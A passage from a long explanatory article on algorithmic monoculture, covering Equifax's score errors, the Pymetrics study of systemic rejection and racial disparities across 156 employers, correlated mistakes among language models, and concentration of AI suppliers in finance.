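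The list comes from a 2022 analysis in which Equifax compared the scores and attributes its server had produced during the three weeks with those from a simulation run after the fix. This was possible because a single supplier had made all the calculations and could link each result to a person and a customer. Those records also showed whose wrong scores had reached someone else, which people must prove to claim damages under the Supreme Court's *Ramirez* decision. Equifax could not recalculate scores that other companies had produced with its attributes, but the agreement also covers people with wrong attributes, so they do not have to prove that another company's score was wrong.

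Recalculating the scores also avoided a dispute like the one Robbin Ward lost, which depended on whether he or his daughter was telling the truth. The correct score was the one the same model would have produced with the right date, so nobody had to agree on whether the model rated borrowers well. By contrast, an AI system's score of a job applicant may have no agreed correct value.

Equifax could calculate what each score should have been, but not what each lender would have done with it, because lenders set their own cutoffs and prices. The class also includes only the people Equifax's analysis identified. The borrowers' lawyers obtained the company's data and hired experts, but anyone the analysis missed will receive neither a notice nor a payment. They would keep the right to sue, but would probably never learn that their score had been wrong.

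## One vendor's hiring algorithms at 156 employers

Employers that screen job applicants with the same vendor's software rely on the same calculation, as the lenders who bought Equifax's scores did. But a hiring algorithm can reject the same person at many companies while working as its developer intended, so it is much harder to tell whether the rejections are errors.

The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, in which Bommasani and colleagues followed applicants across 156 employers that all used the same vendor, Pymetrics. Pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Because the records cover many employers, they can show whether a person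 rejected by one company was also rejected by the next. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto their findings.

### From games to a recommendation

Applicants for these jobs each played 12 or 16 short online games on Pymetrics' platform. The games were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. The software turned each applicant's gameplay into a long list of features.

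For each client, Pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random players in Pymetrics' database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for people who played more like the employees. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

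The employers' models had a lot in common. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache or a noisy room, those results would count with every employer they applied to during that time. The random players in the training data also came from a single database, although each employer chose which of its own staff the model should learn from.

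The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, linking 142 pairs of employers. But very few people applied to different employers through the same model, so shared models explain little of the overall pattern.

### How often every position rejected the same person

Bommasani and colleagues grouped people by the number of positions they had applied to. For each group, they compared the observed rate of systemic rejection with the independence baseline. Systemic rejection here means that Pymetrics recommended a person for none of the positions they had applied to.

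Let *s*ⱼ be the share of applicants whom Pymetrics recommended for position *j*. To get the baseline, multiply the rejection rates of the positions that each person *i* applied to, then average the results over all *N* people in the group:

P(baseline) = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − *s*ⱼ)

For example, someone who applied to three positions with rejection rates of 30%, 40% and 60% would contribute 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 7.2%, to the average.

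Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications (0.418^4) and 0.02% for ten. The exact baseline is probably somewhat higher, because rejection rates varied between positions and the same applicants may have chosen several with high rates. The observed rate was still significantly above the baseline at every number of applications.

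The result for four applications is much more reliable than the result for ten, because it covers 35,712 people, of whom roughly 3,600 received no recommendation. The gap looks most dramatic at ten applications, but only 522 people applied to that many positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

These rates are based on positions, not employers. The average employer in the data had 11 positions, and Pymetrics used only 555 models for all 1,746 positions. Someone with four rejections might therefore have received several of them from one company, or even from one model, which would be less worrying than being rejected by four different companies.

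Also, applicants who get a job have little reason to keep applying, so the people who made four or ten applications probably include a disproportionate number whom earlier models had rejected. This could push the observed rate above the baseline even if the models had nothing in common.

The study also treats "not recommended" as a rejection. This is reasonable for positions that received an average of 2,404 applications, far too many for staff to read. But the paper cites research on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. If each of four employers independently considered a quarter of the applicants Pymetrics did not recommend, only about a third of the people it did not recommend to any of the four would be passed over by all of them.

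Applicants rejected from every Pymetrics position were not necessarily shut out of work either, since many employers did not use Pymetrics. A more dominant vendor could do more harm. HireVue supplied over 60% of the Fortune 100 in 2023. Kathleen Creel, one of the study's authors, warned that a dominant vendor's quirks can spread across a whole sector (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). The effect on jobs would also depend on how employers filled their vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, one firm may hire someone another passed over, even if both use the same algorithm.

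### Testing applicants on jobs they never applied for

A trained model gives the same output whenever it receives the same data, so the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked Pymetrics to run their data through 495 models. Because the company had changed its infrastructure, it could produce results for only 939 of the applicants.

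None of the 939 applicants was rejected by every model. The least successful was still recommended by 52 models, or 11%, so people rejected by every model are probably very rare. But the sample is too small to rule them out. If they made up 0.3% of all applicants, or about 10,000 people, there would still be a 6% chance that the sample included none of them.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They listed the models that had assessed each person, then added every model that had assessed another applicant who shared at least one model with that person. For example, someone who had applied for a bank's analyst job might also be tested for other jobs that the analyst applicants had applied for. This raised the average number of models available per person from about one to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's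 list and counted how often all of them rejected the person.

In the simulation, the rate of systemic rejection first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. This result is more convincing than the observed rates because simulated applicants don't stop after a success, and because the simulation counts models instead of positions, which might share a model. It shows that Pymetrics' models tended to reject the same people.

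The figure of 25 is an average, and some people would need many more applications. If the applicant with 52 recommendations tried ten models at random, all ten would reject them about a third of the time. After 25 attempts, they would still have a 6% chance of no recommendation. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a human recruiter considers, so getting an interview would usually take even more applications.

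### Racial disparities hidden by an average

Under US guidelines, a hiring procedure may deserve investigation if it selects one racial group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. This is called adverse impact. Across all positions combined, Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' own researchers had also found no problem in pooled results.

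The guidelines are meant to apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues applied them this way, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants, respectively. If the algorithms had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, almost 41,000 more applications would have succeeded.

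Pooling can hide such disparities because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, gives an example. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group sends equal numbers of applications to both kinds of job, the vendor recommends 55% of each group overall, even though Black applicants for finance jobs are half as likely as white applicants to be recommended. A vendor that serves many employers can easily report such an average, and official guidance on New York City's law about hiring algorithms appears to tell auditors to pool data this way.

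The games included no questions about race, and Pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model during training. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, suspects that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*). One game, for example, measures people's tolerance for risk by having them pop balloons, and a person living in poverty may have good reasons to be more cautious. The models may also have learned from employees who were not very diverse, though the researchers could not check this.

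Adverse impact can justify an investigation without any evidence about how good the applicants were. It does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that its business needs the test. A finding of adverse impact also doesn't depend on employers sharing a vendor, since a company with its own algorithm could have the same disparity.

### Would separate employers have agreed anyway?

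Pymetrics' models may agree because they rely on the same games and the same vendor's methods. They may also agree because some applicants are better suited to the jobs they apply for. Ten careful interviewers working independently might all reject an applicant who is weak at the work. The independence baseline doesn't allow for this, because it uses the positions' rejection rates and ignores differences between applicants.

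Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak. Every employer decides separately, rejecting each strong applicant with a probability of 20% and each weak one with a probability of 65%. The average rejection rate is 42.5%, close to Pymetrics' 41.8%, and the baseline for four applications is 3.3%. But the share rejected by all four employers is

(0.2^4 + 0.65^4) / 2 = 9.0%

This is almost as high as the 10% in the Pymetrics data, although these imaginary employers share nothing. With ten applications, the same assumptions give 0.7%, which is well below the observed 4% but about 35 times the baseline. A wider spread between strong and weak applicants would raise both figures. The example shows only that a large excess over the baseline is possible without a shared vendor, not that Pymetrics' applicants differed this much.

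Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that independent decisions can explain any pattern of agreement if the baseline allows for enough hidden differences between cases. They tested this on AI models answering multiple-choice questions. When they accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. Similarly, some job applicants may be harder to recommend than others.

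One remedy would be to estimate each applicant's strength and add it to the baseline, but the estimate has to come from a source other than Pymetrics' scores. If it came from those scores alone, a quirk in all of Pymetrics' models would make the affected people look like weak applicants. The same kind of problem appeared when Jo and colleagues analyzed only models of the same type, which they expected to be highly correlated. Their method treated the models' shared quirks as differences in difficulty, so the correlation seemed to vanish until they added other types of model to the analysis.

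Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predict job performance. They write that this affects their finding about systemic rejection, and that they can't tell whether applicants rejected from every position they applied for would have been good at the jobs. Some of their public statements are bolder, such as the claim in their Stanford HAI summary that the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply". Bana was more careful, telling Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

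### The comparison with invented resumes

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for a comparison in which employers did not all use one vendor. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Employers tried to contact 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Bommasani and colleagues counted the rest as rejected and calculated the same rates they had calculated for Pymetrics.

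| Data | Applications per person | People | Rejected by all | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics | 4 | 35,712 | 10% | About 3% |
| Pymetrics | 10 | 522 | 4% | About 0.02% |
| Invented applicants | 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| Invented applicants | 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Invented applicants | 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Invented applicants | 20 | 218 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The Pymetrics baselines here are the rough ones based on the average rejection rate. The baselines for the invented applicants are the researchers' own, and they fit the observed rates well, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.69). The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the Pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single provider.

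But the experiment's design removed most of the reasons for separate employers to agree. Kline and colleagues wanted to isolate the effects of race, sex, age and a few other traits, so they assigned the applicants' remaining characteristics at random. Every applicant had finished high school and had held two or three relevant jobs nearby, and none was weak enough for every employer to reject or strong enough for every employer to want. The researchers also made sure that applicants passed any personality test or other assessment an employer required. The experiment therefore can't show how often real people fail the same kind of assessment at several companies.

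Bommasani and colleagues also partly reconstructed the people in the table. The experiment generally did not send an identical resume to several positions, so they treated resumes as belonging to one person if they had the same name and matched on traits such as race, sex, age group and education. They did not match resumes on work history, so one "person" could have restaurant experience on one resume and shop experience on another. If every employer preferred restaurant experience, they would agree about a real applicant, whose history is the same on every resume, but would disagree about this "person".

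Employers' decisions can look independent in this comparison even when a preference is common among them. The experiment was designed to find racial discrimination, and employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. If every employer had exactly this gap and otherwise decided independently, the share of people rejected by ten employers would rise from 6.39% to 6.44%, far too little to detect among 124 people. Yet Kline and colleagues estimate that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of the jobs.

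Bommasani and colleagues list other differences between the datasets. The Pymetrics data cover jobs up to director level and applicants from around the world, and they record an algorithm's recommendation instead of an employer's phone call or email. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening algorithms too, though from various vendors. The researchers argue, correctly, that the different rejection rates can't explain the contrast, because the baseline adjusts for them. But the baseline does not adjust for differences between applicants, which the experiment removed. Separate human recruiters judging real applicants would probably exceed the baseline too, though neither dataset shows by how much.

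### How to separate the vendor from the applicants

A better comparison would follow the same real people through different kinds of screening. Suppose several thousand people each apply for four similar jobs. Pymetrics screens applicants for two of them, while the other two employers use unrelated methods. If every pair of employers agrees about equally often, differences between the applicants could explain the agreement. If the two Pymetrics employers agree much more often than the other pairs, the shared vendor is probably adding to the agreement.

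This still would not prove that the vendor was making mistakes, because two employers with accurate tests would also agree more often than two that judged people carelessly. To find out whether the rejections are errors, somebody has to see how rejected people perform. In the interview with Smith, Bana advised employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and "see how they fare." If several employers did this, researchers could check how the people whom every model had rejected performed. The rejections would be correlated errors if those people did as well as the recommended ones, and correct if they did badly everywhere.

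Pymetrics' records could show, without any new hiring, whether reusing one game performance for several positions causes some of the systemic rejection. People could play the games again after 330 days, so some applicants may have been judged on one performance for two positions and on a new performance for a third. If their results matched much less often after they replayed the games, reuse would be part of the cause. The comparison would have to allow for practice and for changes in people's skills. Bommasani and colleagues would need new permission to make it, because their access ended on December 31, 2025, and the agreement required them to delete the data within a day.

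## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Pymetrics' clients all relied on one vendor. An employer could instead build a hiring tool on a language model, an AI model that learns from huge amounts of text, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Even if each employer chose a different company's model, applicants might not get a separate judgment from each, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the models may have learned the same mistakes. Researchers can test this more directly than they could with Pymetrics' recommendations, by asking models questions with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

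### Shared data and shared foundation models

When Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis in 2022, they first tested it on training data. From US census records, for example, they trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all three models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different people, drawn at random from the same population. The researchers measured homogenization as

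H = P(every model is wrong about the same person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

where *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the models' individual error rates. The bottom of the fraction is the independence baseline, so H = 2 means that the models all fail the same person twice as often as chance would produce.

Across three datasets and four types of model, H was generally higher when the models had learned from the same records. Each model's error rate was nearly identical whether or not the records were shared, so checking the models' accuracy one at a time would not have revealed the difference. There were exceptions, partly because all the models rarely fail on the same case and small changes in training can alter the count. On the census data, H was much higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1. An audit that compared only racial groups could therefore miss individuals whom every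 model gets wrong.

Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings or necklaces in photos of celebrities, building some on CLIP, a foundation model for images, and training others from scratch. The models trained from scratch failed together more than those built on CLIP, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the celebrity photos, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of sharing, because the models trained from scratch had all learned from the same small collection of photos.

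How developers adapted the foundation model also affected how much models failed together. Models made by training only a final layer on top of an unchanged CLIP failed together more than models made by adjusting all of CLIP. The same was true of RoBERTa, an early language model. But models made with a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, failed together about as much as those made by adjusting all of them. The number of parameters two systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how many mistakes they share.

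### Commercial products that fail together

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues used records of how nine commercial systems, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, performed on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. Three systems judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognized spoken commands and three labelled facial expressions. The table gives four of the eleven results, with baselines calculated by multiplying the three systems' error rates.

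| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Positive or negative text (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

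The observed rate was above the baseline on all eleven datasets. When the most accurate system failed, both of the others also failed in roughly half of cases, so a user who gave up on the best product had only about an even chance that at least one alternative would work.

Making one system more accurate did little to reduce the mistakes it shared with others. Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI texts between 2020 and 2021, correcting 78 mistakes that both competitors had also made. But it also made 78 new mistakes on other texts that both competitors got wrong, so the number of shared mistakes stayed the same. Across all the datasets, mistakes that both competitors also made were 27% of those a system could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix.

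### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied language models on a much larger scale, using the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked how often they chose the same wrong answer.

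HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. If two models that were both wrong picked at random from the three wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time. On average, they agreed 60% of the time. The other leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong on that leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

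Some pairs agreed much more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and a shared base architecture added about 8. On HELM, a shared company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression implies that two HELM models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. An employer that picks a different supplier from its competitors may therefore gain little independence if they all choose from the best models.

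A buyer may also be unable to tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Shared mistakes also make one model a poor check on another. When one model graded the others in the study, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

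### Twenty employers with different models

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies score 60 real resumes against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which up to 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same 15 people, and 75% of applicants would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Using different models prevented most of the systemic rejection that a single model would cause, but left far more than independent choices would. The systemic rejection rate was somewhat higher when every firm used a model from the same company, or when each used one of the latest models.

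Many of these rejections may have been correct. A third of the resumes came from general IT, a third from web development and a third from consulting and finance, so about two-thirds of the applicants for any given job came from a different field. The models could reasonably all reject a finance consultant for a web development job.

To look for errors, the researchers themselves rated 450 of the 1,800 resume-job pairs and subtracted their ratings from the models' scores. The differences had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. This suggests that the models share errors, but the method creates some of the correlation. If a researcher rated an applicant too harshly, every model would seem too generous to that applicant.

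The researchers ran a second simulation in which 30 firms had one vacancy each, so the number of interviews no longer determined how many people found work. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could choose between them. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. The firms hired the highest-rated applicants most reliably when they used the latest models, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

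The "latest" models in these simulations, which included Llama 3.3 and a version of Claude Sonnet from October 2024, are now about two years old. The percentages could be higher or lower for current models, which are much more accurate.

### How many forecasters ten models are worth

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of asking several models. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies, to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, and Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the pairs, and Spiro concluded that the three models were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

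These correlations are less impressive than they look. Suppose two people know nothing about the events and each picks a random number between 0% and 100% for every question, and half of the events happen. Both errors contain the same outcome, which has a variance of 1/4, and each person's guesses add a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is therefore

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

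The models forecast much better than random guessers would, but their average correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself show that they have the same flaws. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common error.

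Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express correlation as an effective number of independent forecasters. Suppose each of *N* forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*

The average of *N*ₑ independent forecasters would have variance σ²/*N*ₑ. Setting the two equal gives

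*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The researchers tested copies of four small open models on questions with two possible answers. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1/0.68, or about 1.47, independent forecasters. In a simulated betting market, groups of 5 to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B got 66% to 70% of the answers right, while a single copy got 70%.

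Begin and colleagues traced part of this correlation to preference training, in which developers teach a model to favor answers that evaluators prefer. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so a developer would have good reason to keep the training. The experiment shows that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but it does not show that the training makes different companies' models more alike.

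### Hard questions and tempting answers

Independent models may all fail a hard question, just as independent employers may all reject a weak applicant. The models may even give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong answers. Suppose that, on every question, models choose one wrong answer in 75% of their mistakes and each of the other two in 12.5%. Two models that err independently would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the questions they both get wrong, which is almost exactly the figure Kim and colleagues observed.

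Jo and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the Kim study, took their multiple-choice data from the same two leaderboards. In simplified form, their baseline, which allows for difficulty, gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess.

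On HELM, this baseline removed most of the excess agreement, but a quirk that all the models share can look like a hard question under it. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that the HELM data are inconclusive. The Hugging Face models were more varied, and their results were clearer. When the researchers allowed for a second kind of ability, these models formed two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families better than the subjects they were good at. Some of the excess agreement among them probably comes from shared origins.

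Begin and colleagues tested copies of the same model, and their results show why it is hard to separate shared error from difficulty. The copies answered separately, so on any given question, one copy's mistake did not make another's more likely. The correlation between copies was 0.68, entirely because the model found some questions harder than others. Whether this is a problem depends on whether other judges find the same questions hard. The correlation between different families of models was 0.40, so much of the difficulty was specific to one family.

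To measure difficulty independently of the AI systems, Toups and colleagues used facial images that had each been labelled by ten people. The three commercial systems were more likely to all fail on images the labellers disagreed about, but they also all failed on some images that nearly all the labellers agreed on. The researchers calculated that difficulty alone could reproduce the overall pattern across their datasets only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

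The researchers also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photos of skin lesions. The doctors' results coincided even more than the models' did. On photos that both doctors judged correctly, the models failed together about as often as chance would predict, which suggests that many of their shared failures involved hard cases. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The doctors' results showed no significant difference by skin tone.

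Findings from comparisons of different models on the same questions or cases hold up best against the objection. Hard questions affect every pair of models, so they don't easily explain why two models with the same architecture agree more than two others, or why Bommasani and colleagues' models failed together more often after learning from the same records. The finding that accurate models share more mistakes is less secure, because such models mostly fail on the hardest questions, which may also have the most plausible wrong answers. The gap between 60% and 33% doesn't reliably measure how much models' common origins add to their shared mistakes.

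Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline and included newer models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match, which accounts for some wrong answers being more common than others. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected, and the excess was about 14% of the largest possible.

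This baseline could be wrong in either direction. It uses each model's overall error rate and doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, so part of the 14% may reflect difficulty. But if all 38 models have learned the same false belief, the baseline counts their agreement on it as chance. The result is good evidence that recent models still share some mistakes, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many.

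### How to make models fail separately

A buyer who wants two models that fail on different questions can't rely on who made them. Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide in the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much more a compression program could shrink two models' responses together than separately. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they rated two models as more different when their responses shared fewer patterns.

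The most different pairs of models shared about half as many excess wrong answers as the most similar pairs, 9% of the possible maximum compared with 17%. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks after the researchers controlled for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning, but it was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Anyone who can send prompts to the models can use the method. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way would give better answers.

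Begin and colleagues tried several ways to make ten forecasters more independent. Telling copies of one model to play different roles, such as a skeptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Varying the copies' "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, lowered the correlation about as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Mixing two families of models lowered the correlation the most, to 0.40. Even then, the ten forecasters were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

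A lower correlation is not always an improvement, because it can result from more random mistakes. With every copy set to a very high temperature, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell from about 70% to 62%.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with only one dataset could, in theory, produce *k* models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. If each model had its own independent dataset and a probability *q* of being wrong about a given person, all of them would be wrong with probability *q*^*k*. With a single dataset, the result depends on why the models are wrong.

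Sometimes the cause is a random choice that the software makes during training, and retraining with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for training methods that are stable, meaning that if the random choices stay the same, two datasets from the same population usually lead to the same prediction about a person. Let ρ now be the largest probability that the two predictions differ. If *q* is below 1/2, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

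P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

With *q* = 10%, ρ = 1% and five models, the limit is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and applies to at least 90% of datasets. Five independent datasets would do much better, at 0.001%. Stable training also needs a lot of data. If developers need only a few models and have no other reason to want stability, the researchers therefore advise collecting a larger dataset and training each model on a separate part of it.

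Retraining does not help if the dataset lacks the necessary information. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual work history. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group (0.999^1000). If it does, every model trained on it might reject the group's members. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data. Cutting the risk that all the models fail the same person by another factor of ten takes about the same amount of extra data each time.

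If collecting more data is impossible, dividing the existing data between two models may help prevent both from being wrong about the same person. Each model learns from less data, but under certain conditions the rate of these shared errors is lower than the usual worst-case estimate of the error rate for one model trained on all the data. One condition is that some rule the models could learn is perfectly accurate, which is unlikely in hiring or lending.

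The theory covers models that make yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave shared foundation models to future work. But the distinction between the two causes probably applies to those models too. Giving ten copies of a model different roles or temperatures doesn't supply information that was missing from its training. For that, a deployer would need to add its own data or use a model trained on different sources. Such a model may be hard to find because, as Spiro notes, the major language models all learn from large parts of the same public internet.

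## Banks and other institutions that rely on the same AI suppliers

When several institutions use the same AI model, its errors could lead all of them to wrongly refuse the same people. How many people this affects depends partly on how many suppliers the institutions actually choose between. The best evidence comes from finance, where regulators have started counting suppliers.

### How few suppliers there are

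The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on October 26. Of the 196 responding firms, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems these firms listed, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems firms rated highly material, the suppliers' share rose from 35% to 53%. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the firms' relationships with cloud and computing providers.

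Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that highly material systems grew in number but fell as a share of the total. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the number of highly material systems from outside suppliers rose by more than half in two years (0.53 / 0.35 = 1.51). But the regulators warn against comparing the surveys directly because they differed in scope and respondents. Ten firms also reported 43% of all the systems.

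The 79% figure is weak evidence of shared decisions, since two banks can rent computers from the same company and run unrelated fraud models on them. The market for models matters more. The Bank of England's earlier *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that the three largest suppliers had 73% of the cloud market, 44% of the market for models and 33% of the market for data. The 44% figure is now two years old, which is a long time in this industry.

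Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many firms used more than one. If firms choose independently, two picked at random would both use OpenAI's models 58% of the time (0.76²), though one might use them to summarize meetings and the other to assess loans. Among the regulators surveyed, 48% also used OpenAI's models. A regulator that checks a bank's decisions with the same model the bank used could easily miss the model's mistakes.

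### An outage or the same wrong decision

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators across countries. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) treats dependence on a few suppliers and "market correlations" as separate problems. Dependence on a few suppliers includes the risk that one fails and stops many firms at once. Market correlations arise when firms with similar models or data make the same choices.

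Suppose 20 lenders check loan applications with a model that one company hosts. If the service fails for an afternoon, none of the lenders can finish their checks. The failure is obvious, and the lenders work through the backlog once the service returns. The delay affects people who applied that day but leaves nothing on their records.

Now suppose the service keeps running but misjudges a few hundred good applicants. Unlike the first failure, this one resembles a false flag. All 20 lenders refuse these applicants, and would refuse them again next month. No lender sees anything unusual, because its overall refusal rate looks normal.

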